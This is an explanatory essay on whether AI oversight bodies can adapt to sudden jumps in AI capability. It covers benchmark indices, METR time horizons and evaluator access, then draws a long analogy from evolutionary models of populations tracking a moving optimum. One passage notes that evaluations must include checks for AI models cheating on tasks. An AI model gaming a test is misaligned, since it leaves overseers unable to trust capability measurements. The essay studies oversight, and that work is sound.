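# Can oversight institutions keep pace with discontinuous jumps in AI capability?

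## The question, the institutions and the measures

Oversight institutions for artificial intelligence (AI) are the regulators, company safety teams, outside evaluators and other bodies that detect and limit harm from AI systems. They use rules, tests and defences designed for the AI of a particular date. A legislature that writes a law around chatbots has to revisit it once companies sell agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Next year's systems may correctly answer every question in a test that is hard enough for this year's.

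What happens when capability (what an AI system is able to do) advances before anyone has revised the rules, tests and defences? The answer depends partly on how it advances. If capability climbs steadily, institutions may always be somewhat out of date and still cope. Capability may also jump. A jump, or discontinuity, is a single step well above the previous trend, and its size is measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. A regulator that revises its guidance every year could handle a modest climb but have nothing ready for a jump. If a climb is steep enough, yearly revision may never catch up with it either.

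### The three groups that have to adapt

Governments can compel compliance through legislatures, which pass laws, and regulators, which interpret and enforce them. Some governments also run institutes that test AI models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The European Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models in the European Union.

AI companies have access to a new model before anyone else, and their safety teams test it before release. Several companies have published safety frameworks that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company commits to stronger safeguards. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it announced that the model meets the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 as a model from its most powerful class that it had "made safe for general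 use".

This section groups outside evaluators with the companies because they depend on the companies for access. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit, has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, which have given it access to models and credits to run them. It also gives technical help to the European AI Office. The terms of access matter because companies can limit what evaluators publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators went inside Anthropic to judge how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. They could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. Officials who read the assessment therefore could not see most of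 that evidence.

Wider society is the largest group and the least organised. It includes the people who maintain software and have to repair flaws that attackers can find with AI, employers who decide which work to hand over to AI, and schools whose exams relied on pupils writing their own essays. Few of them would say they oversee AI, but the damage from a new capability depends partly on them, since a server with up-to-date software is harder to break into whether or not a country has an AI law.

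### What keeping pace means

An institution's lag is the gap between its current state and the state that present conditions require. Its adaptation time is the time it needs to notice a change in AI capability, decide on a response and put that response into effect. The institution keeps pace if it completes these steps before the harm from its lag becomes irreversible.

This definition allows some lag. If AI can pass a school's exams for a year, that year's marks are unreliable, but the school can set better exams the next year. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies if the model turns out to be dangerous. Adapting within twelve months might be fast enough for the school but too slow for whoever has to deal with the copies.

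Even detecting a jump in capability takes time. To measure one model, METR makes six attempts at each of its tasks, about a thousand runs in all, which in theory take about a day. In practice, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and checks for cheating stretch this to at least one or two weeks. That is fast compared with a government ministry, but evaluators cannot start until they have the model. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* notes that independent testers could not evaluate Claude Mythos 5 because Anthropic had not released it to the public. They could test Fable 5, but its safeguards affected the results. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran the model, an older one, Claude Opus 4.8, replaced it on roughly 8 percent of the tasks.

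### Measuring capability

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to score and compare models. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. A better model could hardly score higher, so the benchmark is no longer useful for comparing the strongest models. Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate in this way within one to three years. A regulator who wrote a benchmark score into a rule would probably have to rewrite the rule just as often.

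Epoch AI built the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) to get round this. It combines many benchmarks, 41 by Epoch AI's count, into a single scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), written by Epoch AI and Google DeepMind researchers with Google DeepMind funding, describes the approach. Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different exams. If some students sat both an easy exam and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second was, and the examiners can then place everybody on one scale. The ECI uses the results of models that have taken several benchmarks in the same way.

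In Epoch AI's methodology each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how sharply scores rise around that point. As an example, Epoch compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more ECI points on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. The same rise in score can therefore reflect a much smaller gain in capability on one benchmark than on another, which is a good reason not to infer jumps in capability from a single benchmark.

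The scale's zero point and units are arbitrary, so only differences between models' scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. In its newsletter of November 11, 2026, Epoch reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the record at 174. That is 24 points above GPT-5, compared with the 20 points between the two anchor models.

Several things escape the index:

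- It averages over abilities. When GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166, as Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reported, it scored 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. An overseer worried about hacking needs the score for that skill, and Epoch calculates a separate one for cybersecurity.
- Developers can tune models to do well on well-known benchmarks, which inflates their scores.
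- The scores carry error. Epoch AI's data gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with a range from 149 to 157, and scores can shift a little whenever Epoch adds results and refits the whole model.
- Benchmarks differ from jobs. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of the index.

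METR's time horizon instead measures AI capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has the AI attempt the same tasks and fits a curve of its success rate against human time. The time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. An 80% horizon is calculated the same way and is shorter.

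A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the tasks, not how long the AI works on them; the AI usually finishes much faster than a person would. The AI's success rate also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

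By November 2026, recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays that figure from The Information, a technology news site. The figure comes from a new set of tasks, which METR needed because models had outgrown the old one. In January 2026 METR had 228 tasks, of which only 31 took a person eight hours or more, and it later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The new set can measure longer horizons, but most of its human completion times are estimates. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), who work at METR, also say in the title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving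 rapidly* that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis treating the human times as uncertain. The estimated doubling time of the horizon changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people. The estimated speed of progress is therefore more reliable than the estimated horizon at any one date, although the blogger could not test for the bias that would arise if stronger people had attempted the harder tasks.

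The larger omission is work that no program can mark. METR's original tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and METR compares its human testers to new hires who do not know the project. For its November update, it added tasks that call for judgment. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful, though the newest models came close. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work to calculate that horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, at an 80% success rate. His multiples depend on converting ECI scores into time horizons, so they could be far off. OpenAI agrees with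 him on the direction, having reported that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones.

Comparing the speed of progress in two periods also requires a scale on which equal distances stand for equal amounts of progress. Epoch AI designed the ECI so that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that any existing measure achieves this and compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions fix the spacing. The time horizon has a similar problem over part of its range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for an AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes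 to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Uneven spacing matters less when comparing two models released in the same month, because that comparison only requires knowing which one is ahead.

### Why look to biology

Biologists who study populations in a changing climate face a similar problem but have better units for measuring it, such as degrees and days. *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment* (Chevin, Lande and Mace, 2010) models how fast an environment can change before a population dies out. A bird that feeds its chicks on insects can illustrate the few terms needed to follow the reasoning.

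A *trait* is a measurable characteristic of an organism, such as the date a bird lays its eggs. *Fitness* is an individual's success in leaving surviving offspring. A pair whose eggs hatch when insects are most plentiful raises many chicks, and fitness falls the further the laying date is from the best one.

*Heritable variation* is the part of the difference between individuals that parents pass on through their genes. Suppose that warmer springs bring the insects out earlier, and that the birds that breed successfully lay four days earlier than the average bird. If a quarter of the variation in laying dates is heritable, their offspring will lay about one day earlier than the previous average. If none of it is heritable, the next generation will lay as late as the last, even if many chicks starve. A *generation* is the average age of the parents of newborns. The one-day shift happens once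 per generation, so a species with a one-year generation can move ten days in a decade, while one with a ten-year generation can move only one day.

This work is a candidate model for AI oversight because it separates the speed of a change from its size. Suppose the insect peak moves 20 days in total. If the shift were spread over a century, it would average a fifth of a day per year, and the short-lived species could follow with a small lag. If it happened in a single spring, most chicks would starve, and the population's survival would depend on how many birds were left and whether some of them already laid very early. For steady change, biologists therefore calculate a critical rate, the fastest sustained change that a population can follow without declining to extinction. For sudden change, they ask how large a step the population can survive.

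Complaints that AI is moving "too fast" often fail to distinguish rapid progress from sudden jumps. If capability rises 20 ECI points over two years of small releases, a regulator has time to revise its rules several times. If the same rise comes in one release, the regulator has to respond with the staff, powers and plans it already has. Some researchers have suggested that human societies, too, can collapse from a change they would have survived had it come more slowly. But an agency can also redesign its rules on purpose, or copy another agency's in an afternoon, and the birds have no equivalent of either.

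## Following an optimum that moves at a steady rate

For birds that feed their chicks insects, warmer springs keep moving the best laying date earlier. That date is a moving optimum, meaning that the best value of the trait in its environment changes over time. Lynch and Lande (1993) calculated how fast an optimum can move before the population evolving to track it dies out. Bürger and Lynch (1995) extended the calculation and checked it against simulated populations. Kopp and Matuszewski (2013), in *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits*, review the models that followed, most of which keep the same four core quantities and simple algebra.

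### The lag and the critical rate

It is convenient to measure the trait in standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread between individuals, and time in generations. If one standard deviation of laying dates is five days, a bird that lays ten days late is two standard deviations from the optimum. The four quantities are:

- *G*, the heritable variance. The total variance is 1 in these units, so *G* = 0.5 means that half of the variation is heritable.
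- *s*, the strength of selection, which sets how steeply growth falls with distance from the optimum.
- *r*, the growth rate per generation of a population whose average is exactly at the optimum.
- *k*, the distance the optimum moves per generation.

The lag *L* is the distance between the population's average and the optimum. It reduces growth, and the cost rises with its square:

growth = r − sL²/2

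The lag also drives evolution. Birds closer to the optimum leave more offspring, so the average parent lies closer to it than the average bird does, by about *s* × *L*. Offspring inherit the fraction *G* of that difference. Each generation the population therefore closes the gap by *GsL*, while the optimum moves away by *k*:

change in lag per generation = k − GsL

A population that starts at the optimum feels almost no pressure to change, so at first it falls behind at nearly the full speed *k*. As the lag grows, selection strengthens and evolution speeds up, until the two terms cancel:

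settled lag = k / (Gs)

From then on the population moves as fast as the optimum and stays a fixed distance behind it. It cannot catch up, because selection moves it only while it lags behind.

Whether it survives depends on its growth rate at the settled lag. Growth is zero when sL²/2 equals *r*, which makes the largest tolerable lag √(2r/s). The critical rate is the speed at which the settled lag reaches that limit:

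critical rate = Gs × √(2r/s) = G√(2rs)

If *G* = 0.5, *s* = 0.05 and *r* = 0.1, the tolerable lag is √4, or 2 standard deviations, and the critical rate is 0.05 standard deviations per generation. A bird that breeds yearly, with a standard deviation of five days in laying date, could then lay up to ten days late and follow an optimum that moves up to a quarter of a day per year.

| Speed of the optimum, per generation | Settled lag | Growth per generation |
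|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.2 | +6.4% |
| 0.05 (the critical rate) | 2.0 | 0 |
| 0.06 | 2.4 | −4.4% |

When the optimum moves at a rate of 0.06, the population halves about every 16 generations once its lag behind the optimum is steady. That rate is only a fifth faster than the maximum the population could survive.

Doubling the heritable variance doubles the critical rate, but doubling the growth rate raises it by only about 41%, because *r* is under the square root. Cutting *s* to a quarter of its value makes a given lag less damaging, so the tolerable lag doubles to 4 standard deviations. But the population also responds more slowly, and the critical rate halves to 0.025. Kopp and Matuszewski call weak selection under a moving optimum a "slippery slope" because the population falls far behind the optimum before selection pulls it back.

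Very strong selection also harms the population. Even when the average laying date is optimal, some individuals lay too early or too late, which lowers the population's growth rate. In the example, the reduction is 0.025 per generation and is already included in *r*, so a population of identical, perfectly timed birds would grow at 0.125. If that 0.125 stays fixed while selection strengthens, the critical rate peaks at 0.0625, when *s* is 0.125. At an *s* of 0.25, the population cannot grow even if the optimum stands still.

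When the optimum moves faster than the critical rate, a population usually still has heritable variation, and the better-timed birds still out-breed the others. The population dies out because, as Kopp and Matuszewski explain, every individual is so far from the optimum that even the better ones leave too few offspring. Natural selection can continue while a population shrinks, because it depends on differences between individuals rather than on how many offspring they leave in total.

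### Generation time and plasticity

Conservationists measure warming in degrees per year, so they need the critical rate in those units. Chevin and colleagues supplied a version for this purpose. With *G* for the heritable variance, as above, their formula is

critical rate = √(2rγ/T) × G / |B − b|

Here γ is the strength of selection (*s* in the example), *r* is the maximum growth rate per year, and *T* is the generation time in years. A longer generation lowers the critical rate in two ways. It means fewer rounds of selection per year, which is the *T* in the formula, and long-lived species also tend to have a lower *r*. Growth per generation is similar across many groups of species, so *r* is roughly proportional to 1/*T*, and so is the critical rate.

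For each degree of warming, *B* is how far the optimum moves and *b* is how far individuals adjust through plasticity, meaning without genetic change. For example, a bird can lay earlier in a warm spring than it did in a cold one. Suppose each degree moves the optimum laying date five days earlier and plasticity covers three of those days. Evolution then has to supply only two, so the population can withstand warming two and a half times as fast as it could without plasticity.

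The denominator approaches zero as *b* approaches *B*, so small errors in measuring plasticity can change the answer enormously. For example, Pagel, Gardner and Meade (2025), in *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change*, cite an estimate that great tits could withstand nearly 0.5°C of warming a year, about 25 times the present global rate of 0.02°C. With plasticity set to zero, the estimate falls to 0.028°C, barely above the present rate. Kopp and Matuszewski describe a separate study that applied the formula to a Dutch population of great tits and predicted, oddly, that faster warming would help the birds survive. The researchers attributed this to their use of average spring temperature, which tracked the true cause of the best laying date less closely as warming sped up.

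Plasticity can also lower *r* if the ability to adjust uses up energy. Chevin and colleagues show that if this reduction is large enough, an intermediate amount of plasticity gives the highest critical rate. Plasticity also depends on a reliable cue. Chevin and Bridle (2025), in *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence*, note that in a randomly fluctuating environment, the risk of extinction is higher when individuals respond more strongly or more weakly than the environment's predictability warrants.

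The formula also assumes that both sexes carry and express the trait. Murray, Wright and Araya-Ajoy (2023), in *Evolutionary rescue from climate change*, halve the critical rate for laying dates because only females lay, so selection acts only through mothers. They then add the influence of males, who can, for example, bring laying forward by feeding their mates or delay it by arriving late at the breeding grounds.

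### Estimates of the limit

Bürger and Lynch estimated that populations can typically sustain a change of at most about 10% of a standard deviation per generation, and speculated that the limit could be as low as 1%. The worked example uses 5%, which lies between the two. Kopp and Matuszewski treat 10% as a rule of thumb for the limit, which strong selection, high heritability or a large population could raise.

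Over 75 to 90 generations, experimenters bred fruit flies whose bristle counts rose by about 20% of a standard deviation per generation. They discarded 80–95% of the flies in each generation and then bred the population back to full size. Nobody restores the numbers of a wild population, so these results don't show that one could sustain the same rate. During one drought, the beaks of Darwin's finches changed by 0.66 standard deviations, and 85% of the birds died.

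Pagel and colleagues tried to narrow the range by simulating 120,000 populations, using measurements from natural populations. Each had 1,000 individuals and its own heritability, mutation rate, strength of selection and speed of environmental change. The optimum began to move after 10,000 generations in a constant environment. Of the 119,984 populations still alive at that point, 5.1% survived the next 240,000 generations, when the experiment ended. The median population lasted 141 generations, or 47 if a population is counted as extinct once half of a generation dies, a loss from which few real populations seem to recover.

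The survivors followed an optimum that typically moved at 3% of a standard deviation per generation, but they had about twice the usual supply of new mutations. After correcting for the extra mutations, the researchers got 1.9%, close to the 2.2% they calculated from Bürger and Lynch's theory. They conclude that sustained genetic change is largely limited to 2–4% per generation or less.

The 5.1% depends on the speeds the researchers used as inputs, so it does not forecast how many species will survive climate change. A few of those speeds exceeded two standard deviations per generation, many times faster than any population could follow. The 2–4% limit is more informative because it describes the populations that kept up, though the middle half of those populations ranged from about 1% to 6%.

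For comparison, Pagel and colleagues used 37 field studies of wild populations in a warming climate, with a median length of 29 years. All but one were on birds. In 25 of the studies, events such as laying or arrival were happening earlier each year, by a median of 2.2% of a standard deviation. With generations of two to four years, that is 4.4% to 8.8% per generation, faster than 68% to 86% of the surviving simulated populations could have sustained. The researchers suspect that species with generations longer than about four years are especially at risk.

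The simulations match the field data less closely than the paper's title suggests. They contain only genetic change, whereas much of the change recorded in the field may be plasticity. According to a review quoted in the paper, no study had yet shown directly that bird breeding times were changing genetically in response to climate change. A bird population changing at 6% per generation may therefore be exceeding its genetic limit or hardly evolving at all. The longer studies did find slower change, and their trend suggests a long-run rate of 2–4% per generation, which fits the simulations better.

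Change at these speeds is hard to measure. Kopp and Matuszewski calculate that a biologist would need to measure almost 800 individuals in each of two populations to have even a 50% chance of detecting a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation between them.

### Falling behind while looking healthy

A population above its critical rate can appear to be adapting well for a long time. In the example, the lag after *t* generations is

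lag = (k / (Gs)) × (1 − e^(−Gst))

When the optimum moves at 0.06 standard deviations per generation, the lag takes about 72 generations to reach the tolerable limit of 2. Births exceed deaths until then. By that point the average laying date has moved 2.3 standard deviations, or more than eleven days, always in the right direction, but the optimum has moved 4.3, or more than three weeks. Someone with 72 years of laying dates would see a species responding quickly to climate change. They would have to know where the optimum is to discover that the species is falling behind, and Pagel and colleagues point out that biologists seldom do.

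A count of the birds may not reveal it either. *Quantitative-Genetic Models and Changing Environments* (Bürger and Krall, 2004) divides extinction into two phases. In the first, the growth rate falls towards zero, but the population stays at its carrying capacity, the number of breeding adults that the habitat can support. Each generation still produces more young than there are places, so every place is filled. In the second phase, which is typically much shorter, there are too few young to fill the places and the population shrinks.

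Part of the reason is that small populations lose heritable variation by chance. If *G* in the example falls from 0.5 to 0.4 as the population shrinks, the settled lag rises from 2.4 to 3, and the decline steepens from 4.4% to 12.5% per generation. With fewer birds, the population then loses still more variation, and the lag grows again.

Bertram, Gomez and Masel (2016), in *Predicting patterns of long-term adaptation and extinction with population genetics*, found a similar pattern in a different kind of model, where the environment worsens in many small steps and the population adapts through new mutations. Fitness fell so fast just before extinction that a sudden catastrophe seemed to have caused it, though there had been none. The threshold was also sharp. Populations died out within thousands of generations when a new challenge arrived more often than about every 150 generations, but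 could last far longer when one arrived every 180.

How much of the decline shows up in a population count depends on what limits the population. Bürger and Krall's populations have a hard ceiling, so a count misses any surplus of young above it. *Ecological limits to evolutionary rescue* (Klausmeier, Osmond and colleagues, 2020) examines models in which crowding reduces growth gradually. In these models, a faster-moving optimum means a smaller population even below the critical rate, so a careful count would give some warning.

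### When selection weakens far from the optimum

In the basic model, selection acts like a spring, pulling the population harder the further it is from the optimum. Osmond and Klausmeier, in *An evolutionary tipping point in a changing environment* (2017), pointed out that all existing predictions of critical rates effectively relied on this assumption. It is a good approximation near the optimum, whatever the true relationship between trait and fitness. But extinction happens far from the optimum, where Klausmeier and colleagues say there is little evidence about the shape of that relationship.

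There is a simple reason to doubt the spring. The squared cost in the basic model grows without limit, yet a bird cannot have fewer than zero chicks. Klausmeier and colleagues therefore consider a birth rate that follows a bell curve around the optimum, with a constant death rate:

growth = e^(−L²/2) − 0.1

They set the heritable variance to 1 and measure the lag in units of the curve's width. The pull towards the optimum is the slope of the curve. It strengthens up to a lag of 1, where the curve is steepest, and weakens beyond that as the curve flattens. At its strongest, the pull moves the population by about 0.61 per unit of time. If the optimum moves faster than that, the population can't keep up and the lag grows without limit.

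This tipping point comes long before the population stops growing. At a lag of 1, the population is still growing at about 0.51 per unit of time, more than half its maximum of 0.9, and growth does not reach zero until the lag is about 2.15. Applying the basic formula to the same population, using the curve's shape at the optimum, gives a critical rate of 1.34, more than twice the true limit.

Slowing the environment down again may not help either. Suppose the lag has reached 2 when the speed of the optimum drops to 0.3, about half the tipping rate. A population with a small lag could easily follow at that speed. At a lag of 2, however, the pull moves the population by only 0.27, so it keeps falling further behind, although it is still growing slightly at that moment. The optimum would have to slow further, and soon, because the pull weakens as the lag grows.

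The warning signs depend on how the organisms reproduce. In *Adaptation to a changing environment* (2022), an analysis of sexual and asexual populations under weakening selection, the lag of an asexual population grows without bound as the speed approaches the tipping point, which an observer could notice, while the lag in the sexual model stays bounded right up to that point. Tipping points can also arise with the original squared fitness penalty. Klausmeier and colleagues find that if crowding and a poor match with the environment jointly raise the death rate, a dense population undergoes stronger selection, keeps a small lag, and can survive somewhat above the usual critical rate. If its numbers drop, selection relaxes, the lag widens and the population collapses.

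### What the model assumes

The formula for the critical rate treats the heritable variance, *G*, as a constant, but a moving optimum can increase it, because alleles (variants of a gene) that used to be rare and harmful become useful and spread. Kopp and Matuszewski report rises of up to fourfold in simulated populations with more than 5,000 effective breeders, but little change below 200 to 300. Since the critical rate is proportional to *G*, a fourfold rise would quadruple it, though the rise takes time and may come too late when change is fast. Variance can also shrink. In a 60-year study of great tits, the variance in laying dates roughly halved. Bürger and Krall doubt that large numbers alone offer much protection. Even a large population may not last long when the optimum moves by around 10% of a standard deviation or more per generation.

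*Failure of the fittest* (2026) reports that finite asexual populations can also collapse unexpectedly when the optimum moves at a speed that, in theory, an infinitely large population could survive. Few individuals have the best trait value, and once the last of them disappears by chance, average fitness drops abruptly.

Another assumption is that only one trait matters, but genes often affect several. Bürger and Krall simulated a second trait, governed by the same genes, whose optimum did not move. Stronger selection on that trait always made extinction happen sooner, partly because it removed mutations that would have helped the population follow the moving optimum. But if traits tend to vary together in the direction the optimum is moving, the critical rate is high.

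The model also assumes that the optimum moves smoothly, whereas weather fluctuates. In some of Bürger and Lynch's simulations, adding mild random fluctuations to a steady trend made populations die out at least ten times sooner on average. The effect was largest where the trend alone posed little danger. Kopp, Nassar and Pardoux show in *Phenotypic lag and population extinction in the moving-optimum model* that chance makes the lag fluctuate even under a perfectly smooth trend, so a population below the critical rate will also die out eventually. Extinction is therefore certain above the critical rate, but a population just below it may also die out soon.

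The last assumption is that the optimum moves at speed *k* whatever the population does. This is reasonable for a bird species and the global climate, but less so when the environment includes other species, since predators, prey and competitors also evolve and respond to one another. A competitor can slow a species' adaptation by reducing its numbers, and therefore its heritable variation. It can also speed up adaptation if it harms most the individuals that lag furthest behind, because this pushes the population towards the new optimum.

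## Surviving an abrupt shift

Barring bad luck, a population can follow a moving optimum for as long as the movement lasts, provided the optimum moves more slowly than the population's critical rate. In an abrupt shift, the optimum moves once and then stays put. The population is furthest from it right after the shift, and its survival depends on whether it can adapt before it dies out.

Gomulkiewicz and Holt (1995), in *When does Evolution by Natural Selection Prevent Extinction?*, analysed whether a population can adapt to an abrupt shift before it dies out. A large enough shift leaves the average individual unable to replace itself, so numbers fall while selection moves the average trait towards the new optimum. Gomulkiewicz and Holt compared the time the population takes to shrink to a dangerously small size with the time selection takes to restore growth. If the population gets dangerously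 small first, it will probably die out. They coined the term evolutionary rescue for cases where a population survives a change that would have caused its extinction without evolution.

A rescued population falls and then recovers, following a U-shaped curve. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, split this curve into two parts for the simplest case, in which a single mutation is enough for rescue. Suppose 10,000 microbes enter a new environment where the ordinary type shrinks by 1% per generation and a rare mutant grows by 2%. The total population falls while mutants are scarce and rises once the mutants' gains exceed the ordinary type's losses. Among populations that survive because of a mutant they already carried, the formula gives an average low point of about 2,600 individuals, a third of them mutants, after about 177 generations. If the mutation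 arises only after the change, the population falls further and takes longer to recover.

### The probability of rescue

Most populations in that position would never recover. Uecker, Osmond and colleagues, in *Modeling evolutionary rescue*, give the general formula:

probability of rescue = 1 − e^(−M × p)

*M* is the expected number of rescue mutants, individuals with a variant that can grow in the new environment. It includes those present at the start and those born during the decline. *p* is the chance that each one leaves enough descendants to keep its line safe from dying out by chance. The term e^(−M × p) is the probability that every mutant fails to do this and the population dies out.

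A mutant may die before it reproduces, however well it suits the environment. If its growth rate is 2%, its chance of establishing is only about 4%. Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, calculated the expected number of new mutants as the starting population times the mutation rate, divided by the rate of decline. A population of 10,000 with a mutation rate of one in a million and a decline of 1% per generation would produce one mutant on average during the entire decline, which gives a 3.9% probability of rescue. With 100,000 individuals the probability would be 33%, and with a million, 98%.

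A harsher environment reduces both numbers in the formula. If the ordinary type shrinks by 2% per generation and the mutant grows by only 1%, half as many mutants appear and each is half as likely to establish itself. The probability of rescue falls from 3.9% to 1%.

Standing variation, the useful variety that exists before the change, improves the odds because it does not depend on how long the decline lasts. A population of 10,000 needs about 75 copies of the 2% mutant on the first day, less than 1% of individuals, for a 95% chance of survival. But it may not have that many. Orr and Unckless calculated a 10.5% chance of rescue from existing variants that had previously made no difference to fitness. The chance was 2.2% for variants that had been slightly harmful, because selection had kept them rare.

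In their 2014 paper, they also found that an existing variant is a likelier source of rescue than a new mutation when the variant's initial share of the population exceeds the mutation rate divided by the rate of decline. Here, that threshold is one individual in 10,000. A faster decline lowers the threshold because it leaves less time for new mutations to appear.

These results cover adaptation through one or a few genes. Uecker and colleagues point out that mutants face less competition and can spread faster when the ordinary type dies off quickly. It is therefore unclear in general whether more stress makes rescue more or less likely. The formula also applies to drug resistance, where the pathogen's rescue harms the patient. Doctors treat HIV, tuberculosis and malaria with several drugs at once partly because the pathogen must then overcome more obstacles before it can grow again.

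If conditions worsen gradually, the speed of the decline affects *M*. *Adapt or perish* (2020), which models microbes in a deteriorating environment, finds that the steepness of the deterioration determines how quickly the ordinary type disappears, and therefore how many mutants appear before it is gone.

### One change at three speeds

The birds from the steady-rate example show how much the speed of a shift matters when many genes affect a trait. Half of the variation in their laying dates is heritable, they can tolerate a lag of 2 standard deviations, and their critical rate is 0.05 standard deviations per generation. Suppose their habitat holds at most 10,000 birds and the optimum moves by a total of 6 standard deviations, or 30 days.

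If the whole shift comes at once, the lag after *t* generations is

lag = 6 × e^(−0.025t)

The birds close 2.5% of the remaining gap per generation. At first, the lag is so large that the population loses more than half its members in one generation. Growth would resume when the lag fell to 2 standard deviations, after about 44 generations. By then the growth rates add up to −11.6, which leaves a calculated population of 10,000 × e^(−11.6), or about 0.09 birds. The calculated population drops below one after 19 generations, when the average laying date has moved 2.3 of the required 6 standard deviations.

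| Duration of the shift | Speed per generation | Largest lag | Lowest population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | – | 6 | 0.09 (extinct) |
| 50 generations | 0.12 | 3.4 | about 100 |
| 200 generations | 0.03 | 1.2 | 10,000 (no decline) |

The optimum moves at more than twice the critical rate for 50 generations. The lag passes 2 after about 22 generations and keeps growing until the optimum stops. The population keeps falling for another 22 generations after that, to a low of about 106, then recovers to 10,000 by around generation 136. It survives because the optimum stops before the lag has fully built up. If the optimum had kept moving at that speed, the lag would have settled at 4.8 and the birds would have died out.

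For an immediate shift, the size matters most. A jump of 3 standard deviations would reduce the population to about 4,200 before it recovered. A jump of 4 would leave about 400, a jump of 5 about 11, and a jump of 6 none. Each additional standard deviation does more damage than the last, so a shift that kills all the birds is not much larger than one they survive comfortably.

A larger starting population would help, but it would have to be about 11 million for the low point after a jump of 6 to be 100 birds. More heritable variation is far more effective. If three quarters of the variation were heritable instead of half, the low point would rise from 0.09 to about 4 birds. Achieving the same improvement through numbers alone would require a starting population of nearly 480,000.

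These figures are averages and probably overstate the survivors' chances. A real population of 100 could die out after a few bad years or lose much of its heritable variation. If selection weakens far from the optimum, the abrupt shift is even deadlier.

### When size matters and when speed matters

The 50-generation result raises the question of how long a change must last before its speed matters more than its size. Arnscheidt and Rothman (2022), in *Rate-induced collapse in evolutionary systems*, answer it with a model similar to the bird model. A population has a single trait, whose optimum rises from 5 to 8 in arbitrary units. The population shrank and then recovered when the rise took 1,200 time steps, but died out when it took 1,000.

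The environment never became uninhabitable in the fatal run. A population with the right trait value would have thrived at 8 just as well as at 5. The population collapsed because the environment changed too fast, and it would have survived the same change at a slower pace. Researchers call this rate-induced tipping. At the more familiar kind of tipping point, a system collapses once conditions pass a fixed limit, however slowly they got there. Arnscheidt and Rothman argue that rate-induced tipping is closely tied to evolutionary rescue, because every failed rescue in their model is a rate-induced extinction.

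They then varied the duration of the change. Adaptation takes about 500 steps in their model, and the results differ on either side of that figure:

- When the change takes much less than 500 steps, the population has no time to adapt, so only the total size matters. Their equations imply that a shift of more than about 1.1 units is fatal.
- When the change takes much longer than 500 steps, the population adapts as it goes, so the speed matters. The limit is then about 0.0022 units per step, however far the optimum eventually moves.

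In the bird example, the adaptation time is 40 generations (1 divided by 0.025). A shift within a few generations is effectively a jump, while one that lasts several centuries is a steady trend. The shift over 50 generations falls in between, and both its size and its speed affect the outcome.

The two models differ in how quickly a population dies out once it has fallen too far behind. Arnscheidt and Rothman's model includes a minimum viable size, below which a population collapses, and population size changes hundreds of times faster than the trait does. A population that passes the tolerable lag therefore has almost no time to recover. In the other model, the birds spend about 50 generations beyond their tolerable lag and still survive, because their population starts large and shrinks more slowly.

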